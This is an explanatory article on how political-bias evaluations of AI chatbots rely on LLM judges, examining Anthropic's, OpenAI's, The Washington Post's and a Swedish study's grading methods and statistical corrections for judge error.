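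Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. They point out that neutrality is subjective and that there are biases in training data, algorithms and users' interactions with models. Stray and colleagues argue that a society benefits from having some models that people on all sides trust, though they don't claim that every model should be neutral. They also argue that developers can measure progress towards this trust without first agreeing on a perfectly neutral text.

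### What a match with the human label means

When political groups read an answer differently, a majority label may represent only one of them. Suppose an evaluator picks three coders at random from a group in which 70% lean the same way politically. On some answers, everyone in the larger camp chooses *neutral* and everyone in the smaller camp chooses *slanted*. The majority label will be *neutral* whenever at least two of the three coders come from the larger camp, which happens with a probability of

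0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With nine coders, the probability rises to 90%. Adding coders makes the label more stable, but also more likely to match the larger camp's view. A judge that always returned *neutral* for these answers would seem very accurate, even though everyone in the smaller camp would reject its labels.

Recruiting equal numbers from each side prevents one camp from outvoting the other, but if the vote is tied, there is no majority label to compare the judge with. The evaluator should therefore also report how often the judge agrees with each group. Stanley and colleagues did this for 398 comments on which their annotators had split two to one about regret. Their model agreed with the Democratic annotator on 55.8% of these comments, the Republican on 53.3% and the Independent on 61.1%. The differences were not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that the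 model favoured one party.

The model sided with the majority on 70.1% of the split comments. A similar figure follows from the 14 political-science tasks. Nakamura and colleagues hid one coder's label at a time and compared it with the models' labels. When the other two coders disagreed, the models matched the hidden label about 65% of the time. Because there were only two possible labels, the hidden label always matched one of the other two, which made it the majority label. Models in both studies therefore chose the minority label on roughly a third of split texts. A standard accuracy score would count these choices as errors, although one of the three people had chosen the same label.

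A judge can also match the combined label more often than people do. On 200 test statements, the climate classifier built by Luo and colleagues agreed with the combined label 75% of the time, compared with an estimated 71% for human annotators. The difference is small for a sample of this size. Even if it is real, it would mean that the classifier had learned the annotators' typical reading, which could still be wrong.

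Consistency can be misleading in the same way. If an answer has two reasonable readings, a judge that always chooses the same one will be more consistent than careful people, but no more correct. Anthropic reported 92% agreement between two models, compared with 85% between people, but this difference doesn't by itself show that the models' judgments are more accurate.

Rewording the instructions can reveal some of this ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues found that for most models, small changes to the prompt altered the label more often on texts that had divided the human coders. An evaluator could therefore have people from different political groups check the answers whose labels change, along with a sample of those whose labels don't.

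## What published evaluations disclose about their graders

Readers can assess a political bias score published by a company or newspaper only if they know who labelled the answers, which rules they followed, and how the labels were checked. Four evaluations from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how much of this they disclose.

AI companies published two of the evaluations, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). In June 2026 The Washington Post published its own test of several chatbots. Much of what follows about that test comes from *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who repeated the test and disputes its conclusion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of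 Technology, tested six models on issues from the Swedish election of September 2026.

| Evaluation | What the grader labelled | Grader | Published evidence about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,350 pairs of answers from each of six models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement with two other models on a sample |
| OpenAI | Answers to about 500 prompts | GPT-5 thinking | Use of reference answers, without an agreement figure |
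| The Washington Post | Answers of up to 30 words | People, apparently | A critic's LLM judge matched 178 of 180 labels |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 146,350 texts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None yet, because a check by two people is unfinished |

### How Anthropic's grader reaches a label

Anthropic combined 150 US political topics with nine kinds of request, such as persuasive essays and jokes, and sent each model two versions of every request, from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether answer A was better, answer B was better, or the two were similarly helpful.

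Anthropic published the grader's full instructions and the prompts. The accompanying description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, explains that a pair counts as even-handed if the grader assigns a probability above 0.5 to "similarly helpful". The score uses this probability rather than the option the grader would name.

This rule matters when the grader's probabilities are spread across the options. If it assigns 0.30 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.45 to "similarly helpful", the pair counts as uneven even though "similarly helpful" is the most likely option. GPT-5, which Anthropic used as a second grader, returns only its chosen option, so with the same probabilities it would probably return "similarly helpful". The two graders therefore follow slightly different rules even with identical instructions.

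The instructions also require the grader to do much more than label a stance. It compares the evidence and persuasiveness of arguments, and the thoroughness, clarity and accuracy of explanations. Some prompts are requests for research that supports a position. If the research is much stronger on one side, an accurate model will write unequal answers, and the grader may mark the pair as uneven even though both answers are honest.

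The headline score also doesn't show which side the uneven pairs favour. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, so about 68 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven. Those 68 could all favour the same side or split evenly between the two. Anthropic could use the grader's probabilities for A and B to report how they split.

### Working back from 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.55

To check the grader, Anthropic had other models label a sample based on 250 prompts for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement that Anthropic must have expected by chance:

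chance agreement = (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.82

Chance agreement is this high because both graders labelled most pairs even-handed. Two graders who each choose that label 90% of the time will agree by chance on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). Anthropic's published scores are consistent with that rate, averaging 89.5% across the six models.

Out of 100 pairs, two such graders would agree that 86 are even-handed and 6 are uneven, and they would disagree on the other 8. Each grader would label 10 pairs uneven, but the other would agree on only 6 of them. The test is meant to find uneven treatment, so the 60% agreement on uneven pairs is more informative than the 92% agreement on all pairs.

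Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed more closely with Claude Opus 4.1, at 94% with a kappa of 0.76. The same calculation gives a chance agreement of about 75%. If both kappas describe even-handedness, as they appear to, Opus must have labelled fewer pairs even-handed than GPT-5 did, by roughly 4 percentage points or more. The top four models in the evaluation, which Anthropic treats as similar, score from 94% to 97%, so switching graders could change a model's score by more than the gap between first and fourth place.

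### Are people the better yardstick?

Anthropic acknowledges that the labels are unbalanced and argues that human agreement is a better guide than any coefficient. Its benchmark is the 85% agreement between people in "a similar pairwise evaluation".

This argument is partly sound, because even careful people can't reach a kappa of 0.80 on some tasks. But comparing people's 85% agreement with the models' 92% is fair only if both labelled the same pairs, or sets with a similar share of uneven pairs. If people chose "even-handed" 90% of the time, their 85% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.17. If they labelled a set split equally between even and uneven pairs, it corresponds to 0.70, which is higher than the 0.55 between Claude and GPT-5. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of uneven pairs, the number of people or the number of pairs.

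The larger omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people, although it reports agreement among people and among models. Grader-human agreement would be the most direct evidence that the grader works, and Anthropic could probably measure it with little extra work by running the grader on the pairs its human raters have already judged.

### Correlations over six models

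Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the six tested models. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for acknowledging opposing views and 0.82 for refusals. The correlations between the two Claude graders were stronger. Anthropic concludes from these comparisons that the results did not depend strongly on the choice of grader.

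Six models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.16 to 0.98, and the interval around 0.76 includes zero. Claude also gave Llama 4 Maverick 66% and the other five models between 89% and 97%, so Llama alone accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance in Claude's scores. If two graders both scored Llama far below the rest, their scores would correlate strongly even if they ranked the other five models differently.

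Llama 4 was also the model on which the two graders disagreed most. Anthropic's staff read some of these cases, and the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 accepted vague answers that avoided the request. GPT-5 also accepted pairs that Claude labelled uneven, in which both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. Anthropic suggests that the two models weigh parts of the rubric differently. Both readings of the rubric are defensible, so Llama's 66% partly reflects Claude's stricter reading, and GPT-5 would presumably have scored Llama higher.

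For opposing views, the grader rates how much an answer hedges from 1 to 5, and an answer normally counts if the combined probability of a 4 or 5 is above 0.5. When Anthropic checked agreement with GPT-5, it lowered that threshold to 0.1 because this brought Claude's labels closest to GPT-5's. The published percentages, such as 46% for Claude Opus 4.1, still use 0.5. The agreement check therefore used labels tuned to match GPT-5's, and the published percentages would probably be higher by GPT-5's standard.

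### When scores approach 100%

Anthropic still reports on even-handedness, but its announcements give fewer details. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It links to the method and the prompts but doesn't name the grader, so readers can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did the grading. A new grader would make the scores hard to compare with those from 2025. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Claude Opus 5.

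In October, Anthropic published *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 a score of 99% for even-handedness. The site retrieved five Anthropic pages and found none that gave the number of prompt pairs, the grader or a confidence interval for that result.

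If the test still used 1,350 pairs, a score of 99% would mean that only 13 or 14 were uneven. In 2025 Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on about 8% of pairs, which would be about 108 in a set that size. The models may have improved this much, but a grader that had stopped detecting subtle differences would produce the same score, and one that always chose "similarly helpful" would produce 100%.

When scores are high, evaluators therefore need to test whether the grader can still detect unequal treatment. They could take pairs of answers that people consider equal, remove the best evidence from one answer in each pair, and count how often the grader rates the pair as unequal. Removing evidence equally often from left-wing and right-wing answers would also show whether the grader detects the loss more often on one side.

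### OpenAI's reference answers

OpenAI wrote questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. Its grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing a political question without good reason

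The grader then gives the answer an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). Among the older models, o3 had the worst average, 0.138, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%.

OpenAI also wrote reference answers as examples of objective replies. Its staff used them to develop the rubric and to check the grader's scores as they revised it. This check is useful for catching false alarms, but it isn't independent, because the same answers helped to shape the rubric. It also can't show how often the grader misses bias, which would require answers that people had already identified as biased. OpenAI published a few such answers with their scores, but no figure for how closely the grader, GPT-5, agreed with people or with another grader.

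Even the reference answers score above zero, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric. This could make OpenAI's improvement look smaller than it is. If the reference answers scored 0.05 and a new model reduced the average from 0.110 to 0.077, the average would fall by 30%, but its distance from the reference score would fall by 55%, from 0.060 to 0.027.

GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the tested models, so it graded its own answers, which scored well. OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts drew more bias from its models than charged conservative ones. The models may well be more biased on those prompts, but a grader that detects liberal slant more readily would produce the same pattern. Human labels for both kinds of prompt would help separate the two explanations. Outsiders can't easily rerun the test with a different grader, since OpenAI published only a simplified version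 of the grader's instructions.

### Fewer than one biased response in 10,000

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure doesn't measure how often responses about politics are biased.

OpenAI doesn't give the share of ChatGPT responses that are political, but Anthropic found that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, 0.01% of all responses would still be a low share of the political ones, at about 0.2% of those in the broad category or 2% of those about elections or voting.

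The grader's miss rate is also unknown. If it missed half of the biased responses, the true limit would be 0.02% rather than 0.01%, and if it missed nine in ten, the limit would be 0.1%. Misses alone are therefore unlikely to make biased responses a large share of all responses, but they could make them a much larger share of political ones. With a 90% miss rate, the 0.2% above would become nearly 2%, and the 2% would become about 20%.

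A more basic gap is that OpenAI doesn't state the score above which a response shows "signs of bias". This threshold must be above zero, because OpenAI's own reference answers score above zero and would otherwise count as biased. A higher threshold would lower the estimated rate. OpenAI doesn't give the sample size either. Even if the grader had found no biased responses, OpenAI would have needed about 30,000 responses to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%.

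### The Washington Post's labels and its prompts

The Post asked chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* used LLM judges and mentions this as a difference from The Post, so people probably labelled the answers in The Post's test. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time and gave both sides in the other 57%.

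Labelling error seems to explain very little of these results. The critic had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol label the original answers, and its labels matched The Post's on 178 of 180. The prompts were a much bigger problem. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, and not to give "the essay" a title. The critic repeated the test, removing these instructions step by step.

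| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left side only | Claude Opus 4.8, left side only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| The Post's instructions, repeated | About the same | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A thirty-word answer has little room for a second argument. A separate fault in the fringe questions was how the test assigned answers to the left or right. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and the test treated "yes" as the right-wing answer, although most Republicans would say no. An answer could therefore be correctly labelled *against* conquest and still be wrongly counted as left-leaning. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least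 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

A model can mention both sides and still recommend one, so the last row doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is nearly neutral. The critic had the judges rescore the answers under a stricter rubric that also counted a preference for one side. The share of answers scored as left-leaning rose from 15.8% to 72.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 0% to 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Changing the definition of bias affected the results far more than any plausible error in applying it would.

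The labels in the repeated test are also less reliable than the 178 out of 180 result implies, because that check used The Post's very short answers. On the critic's own set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accepted only about 85% of the labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the disagreements involved answers written without the word limit, where Claude Fable 5 counted a brief mention of a right-leaning idea as presenting both sides. The critic also labelled 30 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on all of them, but a sample this small is consistent with a true agreement rate from about 89% to 100%.

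The Post's test was also small. Its published percentages are consistent with 30 questions per model. The Decoder reports that Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. If Arya was asked 30 questions, only one or two of its answers can have been labeled right-leaning, so changing a single label could change the ratio greatly.

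### The unfinished check in the Swedish study

Bruinsma and colleagues adapted the method of IssueBench, whose lead author, Paul Röttger, is on their team. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative) and sent the resulting prompts to six models. They received 146,350 usable texts from 148,302 attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave each text one of five stance labels or marked it as a refusal.

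The paper names the grader and defines every label, but according to a footnote, the human check is not complete. The researchers have set aside 540 texts for two people to label. If they divided these equally, each model would have 90, enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. Until they finish, nobody knows how well Gemini labels these Swedish texts. The human labels from IssueBench can't show this, because they were used to check a different judge on English texts.

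The paper includes one indirect test of the grader. When the prompt asked for a text against a proposal, Gemini labelled between 97.0% and 99.3% of the texts as mostly or entirely against, depending on the model that wrote them. When the prompt asked for support, it labelled between 82.9% and 93.2% as mostly or entirely for. A grader that labelled nearly everything neutral would have failed this test. But Gemini saw the prompt, so it could have inferred the text's stance from the request. The test also can't show whether the lower figures for support come from the models or from the grader.

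The study's main results depend on neutral labels. GPT had a neutral majority on 77 of the 107 issues, whereas Grok had an entirely favourable majority on 50. The comparison with political parties is especially sensitive to these labels. Each party's position on an issue is −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, and a model's distance from a party is the average gap between their positions. A model whose texts were all labelled neutral would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from every party would be between 1 and 2. The closest party would be the one that most often chose the milder answers (±1), whatever its politics.

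The reported distances range from 1.45 to 1.92. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers don't claim that any model supports a party. A grader that used *neutral* too often would also push the results towards showing no clear difference between parties.

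Some problems arose before the grading. The researchers' example of a "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already requests one side. This may help explain why no model wrote a majority of its texts against any proposal under neutral prompts. Another problem is that one of the 107 items is the question "How does AI affect society?", which a text can't be for or against.

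The version most people will read, Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), omits much of this information. It describes the labels as neutral, positive or negative, but doesn't mention that a language model assigned them or that the human check is unfinished.

### Should companies grade themselves?

Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who helped run the survey of perceived slant, argues in Free Systems that a company's own model shouldn't decide what counts as biased. He considers the companies' evaluations serious and careful, but gives three reasons for his objection. A model may not detect biases that come from its own training. Models' ratings also often differ from the public's. And even a perfect grader would lack legitimacy, because people won't trust a company's verdict on its own product.

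The first reason is plausible, but Anthropic's results show no obvious sign of self-favouring. Its grader placed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 slightly above both Claude models. This doesn't prove the grader was fair, since a grader biased towards Claude could still rank it third. Claude also had an advantage unrelated to grading, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

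The second reason applies less to Anthropic's grader, which compares how helpful two answers are and doesn't predict how slanted the public will find them.

Hall's point about legitimacy is the hardest to answer, because better statistics won't resolve a conflict of interest. Readers need an evaluator without a stake in the result, but they also need evidence that the labels are right, and an independent evaluator may not have tested its grader. Bruinsma and colleagues, who don't work for any of the companies whose models they tested, have published less evidence about their grader than Anthropic has about its own.

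Hall accepts that automated grading can cover many answers and that others can repeat it. Anthropic's evaluation used 8,100 pairs across six models. If a person needed five minutes per pair, labelling them all once would take 675 hours, and the company would have to pay for more labelling with every new model. Anthropic says its earlier manual version could not have reached this scale.

By publishing its prompts and rubric, Anthropic also partly answers the self-grading objection, because a critic can replace Claude as the grader with another company's model, or with people, and see whether the scores change. Anthropic invites outsiders to do this. By April 2026 it was also working with three organisations, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

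Hall's proposed alternatives also include automated grading. In *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* (2026), he describes how Forum AI, a company he advises, trains LLM judges on the assessments of a bipartisan group of experts. His advisory role gives him a stake in independent evaluation, though it doesn't make his objection wrong. Both sides expect a language model to do most of the labelling, so they disagree mainly about who should write the rubric and check the judge.

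### Neutrality in US government contracts

The US government now requires the AI models it buys to be politically neutral. President Trump's executive order on "woke AI" called for models free from ideological bias, and in December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-26-04 to implement it. As Hall summarises it, the memo sets out two principles. Truth-seeking means prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Ideological neutrality means that a model should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't encode ideological judgments. Federal agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies.

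An agency applying principles like these must still decide which prompts to use, who grades the answers and what score is good enough. Shortly before the deadline, Hall wrote that agencies were trying to work this out with "no established playbook". That suggests the memo did not specify a standard test, although Hall's company would benefit from demand for one.

The government, Anthropic and OpenAI differ on what a test of political bias should measure. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reported in November 2025 that the executive order's definition of political bias refers to the government's own position on disputed subjects such as diversity programmes. Under Anthropic's rubric, a model would score higher for helping both sides of that dispute equally well. Under OpenAI's, it would score lower for presenting either side's opinion as its own.

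An agency can't compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's published results. Anthropic reports the share of answer pairs that pass, while OpenAI reports an average severity score, where lower is better. Each company also chose its own prompts and grader. To compare two bidders, an agency would have to test both models with the same prompts and grader, and have people with different political views label a sample of the answers.

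## How judge error changes an evaluation's result

How much labelling errors matter depends on what the evaluator calculates from the labels. A judge that mislabels 8% of answers can more than triple a model's measured rate of changing sides, but the same judge may still rank several models correctly.

### False changes of side

Suppose an evaluator asks a model each question in two wordings, and a judge labels both answers *for* or *against*. The model actually changes sides on a fraction f of the questions, and the judge mislabels each of the two answers independently with probability e.

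The judge gets exactly one of the two labels wrong with probability 2e(1 − e). A consistent pair then looks like a change, and a real change looks consistent. Two wrong labels do no harm here, because both flip. The evaluation therefore reports

observed change rate = f × [1 − 2e(1 − e)] + (1 − f) × 2e(1 − e) = f + (1 − 2f) × 2e(1 − e)

With f = 5% and e = 8%, the reported rate of change is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.147, or about 18%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model changed sides on 50, but the evaluation reports 182 changes, about 140 of which are labelling errors. False changes outnumber real ones because the model was consistent on 950 questions, and a labelling error on any of them could produce a false change.

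Adding more wordings makes the problem worse if the evaluator requires the same label on all of them. With five wordings and the same 8% error rate, a perfectly consistent model would pass on only 66% of questions. If the errors are independent, taking a majority label over three paraphrases, as Alali and colleagues did, would reduce the error rate to 1.8% and raise the pass rate to 91%.

Judge error doesn't change how models rank against each other as long as the judge is equally accurate on all of them. If it mislabels 8% of each model's answers, true change rates of 5% and 15% would appear as 18% and 25%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. The order can reverse if one model's answers are harder to label. For example, model A might change sides on 5% of questions but hedge, so that the judge mislabels 8% of its answers, while model B changes sides on 10% but writes bluntly, so that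 the judge mislabels only 2%. The measured rates would be 18% for A and 13% for B, even though B changes sides twice as often.

### Errors that repeat, and changes that disappear

Errors on two versions of an answer are rarely independent. A judge that mistakes a certain argument for opposition will probably do so whenever the model uses it. If the errors on the two answers have a correlation of ρ, the chance that exactly one label is wrong falls to

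2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the reported change rate from 18% to about 12%. With a correlation of 1, the judge repeats every mistake on the reworded version, so the reported rate is exactly 5%, even though 8% of the labels are wrong.

Judge error can also hide real changes. If a judge labels every answer *neutral*, the measured change rate is zero for any model. Suppose instead that a judge labels both answers *neutral* on 40% of questions, regardless of content, and labels the rest correctly. If real changes are equally common in both groups of questions, a true change rate of 20% is measured as 12%.

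False changes and missed ones can cancel out, so the total can look plausible even when the judge has flagged the wrong questions. It is safer to have people label both answers in a sample of pairs. The evaluator can then count false and missed changes directly, without assuming anything about how the errors are related.

### A lean that comes from the judge

In an evaluation of political lean, the two kinds of error matter separately. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of *for* answers that it recognises, and its *specificity* is the share of *against* answers that it recognises. Suppose these are 95% and 80%, and the tested model is evenly split. The judge reports

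0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 57.5% *for*

Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for judge error. With 10,000 answers, the usual 95% interval would run from about 56.5% to 58.5%, still centered on the wrong value.

The size and direction of the bias also depend on the model's true lean. The table compares this judge with one that correctly labels 90% of the answers on each side.

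| True share *for* | Reported by the 95%/80% judge | Reported by the 90%/90% judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 26% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% | 86% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true share at which the bias changes direction. The 95%/80% judge overstates support when the true share is below 80% and understates it when the true share is above 80%.

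The symmetrical judge moves every lopsided result towards 50%, so its errors make models look more moderate and less consistent than they are. Neither judge would put models in the wrong order if its error rates were the same for all of them. But the 95%/80% judge would still shrink every gap between models by a quarter, so a difference of 20 points would appear as 15.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

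An evaluator who knows the two error rates can work backwards to the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.575 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.375 / 0.75, or 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by rearranging the equation that produced the 57.5%.

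Correcting for judge error matters most when a label is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. If a judge with those rates flagged 5% of a chatbot's answers as biased, the corrected share would be 2.1%, because most of the flags would be false alarms.

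The denominator of the formula is known as Youden's J, and the smaller it is, the less the result can be trusted. The correction multiplies any error in the numerator by 1.33 when J is 0.75 and by five when J is 0.2.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the answers being corrected as on the answers used to measure those rates. This is doubtful when an evaluator measures the rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. Suppose model A's answers are evenly split, and the judge recognises 95% of those that are *for* and 80% of those that are *against*. Model B's answers are 55% *for*, but B writes more plainly, and the judge recognises 95% of its answers on both sides. The judge reports 57.5% *for* for A and 54.5% for B, although B's true figure is higher. Applying A's error rates to both models gives 50% for A, which is correct, and 46% for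 B, which increases B's apparent deficit from 3 points to 4.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when judges marked two small models' answers to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which have known correct answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

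Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason not to use the same correction for both models, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still favoured Qwen by 8.9 points.

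### Wrong conclusions in 37 labelling tasks

These examples use invented error rates or a single benchmark. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion in practice. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance and political ideology, and had 18 language models label the texts with several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

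They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and another with a model's labels. They counted the result from the model's labels as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. The overall risk in the table gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

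| Source of the labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, and the smallest Llama model did hardly better than random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

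Accurate labels made wrong conclusions less likely but didn't rule them out. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. High agreement among the human coders didn't prevent wrong conclusions either. Conclusions were least reliable when the p-value was close to 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

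Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a dishonest researcher could get a false result by trying every combination of model and prompt and reporting only one. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. The number of attempts explains part of this. Each task had at least 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Restricting the search to the seven best models lowered the 94% figure to 70%.

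The study probably overstates the risk for current judges, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. Its standard is also strict near the significance threshold, where a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion. But people who run political evaluations have the same freedom to choose a judge and a rubric, and small differences between models are common.

Using more human labels reduced the risk most. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%. With 100 human labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for model labels used without a statistical correction. This comparison makes small samples look better than they are, because they rarely produce any significant difference, real or false. Random labels have a low rate of false differences for a similar reason. Choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled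 sample lowered the overall risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. The wording of the prompt explained very little of the variation in risk.

### Correcting the result with a random human-labelled sample

Human labels and judge labels can also work together. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a simple way to combine them:

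1. The judge labels every answer. Say there are 10,000, and it labels 57.5% of them *for*.
2. The evaluator picks 400 answers at random, and people label them without seeing the judge's labels.
3. The evaluator compares the two sets of labels on those 400 answers. If the judge labelled 58% *for* and people labelled 51% *for*, the judge's bias is about 7 points.
4. Subtracting this from the full result gives 57.5 − 7 = 50.5%.

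The method assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy or which side its errors favour, but it requires the 400 answers to be a random sample of the answers being scored. The evaluator must also finish choosing the judge and the rubric before using the sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to build a predictor and to correct it makes the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. Tuning a rubric on the 400 answers would probably have the same effect.

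Each tested model needs its own human-labelled sample. In the example of the 95%/80% judge, the bias is 7.5 points for an evenly split model and zero for one that is 80% *for*. Subtracting 7.5 points from both assumes equal bias and would wrongly lower the second model's score to 72.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it would correctly return 80%, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. Fiedler's biology case shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Labelling a sample from each model avoids both assumptions but takes more human work.

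With a poor judge, the simple subtraction can be less precise than using human labels alone. In the consistency example, if the true change rate is 5% and the judge mislabels 8% of answers independently, people would need to label about 200 pairs to estimate the rate to within 3 points without the judge. Correcting the judge's result to the same precision would take about 550 human-labeled pairs, because the judge adds many false changes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight that depends on how well its labels predict the human ones. With the best weight, about 170 pairs would be enough.

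### Corrected labels for regressions

Many evaluations test what a model's stance depends on, such as the user's politics or the language of the question. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such questions, design-based supervised learning, which corrects the individual labels before they enter a regression.

The evaluator again has people label a random sample, and records each answer's probability of selection, π. A statistical model then learns to predict the human label from the judge's label and other information, such as the topic. To avoid overfitting, it makes its prediction for each answer after training on other answers. Answers outside the sample keep their prediction, g. For an answer that people labelled, the corrected label is

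g + (human label − g) / π

Suppose people label 5% of the answers, and the prediction for one of these labelled answers is 0.8, where 1 means *for* and 0 means *against*. If the human label is *against*, the corrected label is 0.8 − 0.8/0.05 = −15.2. It is so far below 0 because each labelled answer represents 20 answers. The number is meaningless as a label for one answer, but averages and regressions that use all the corrected labels are still correct.

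Answers don't all need the same probability of being sent to people, but each probability must be known and above zero. An evaluator can therefore send people more of the answers on which judges disagree, as long as it also sends some of the unanimous ones.

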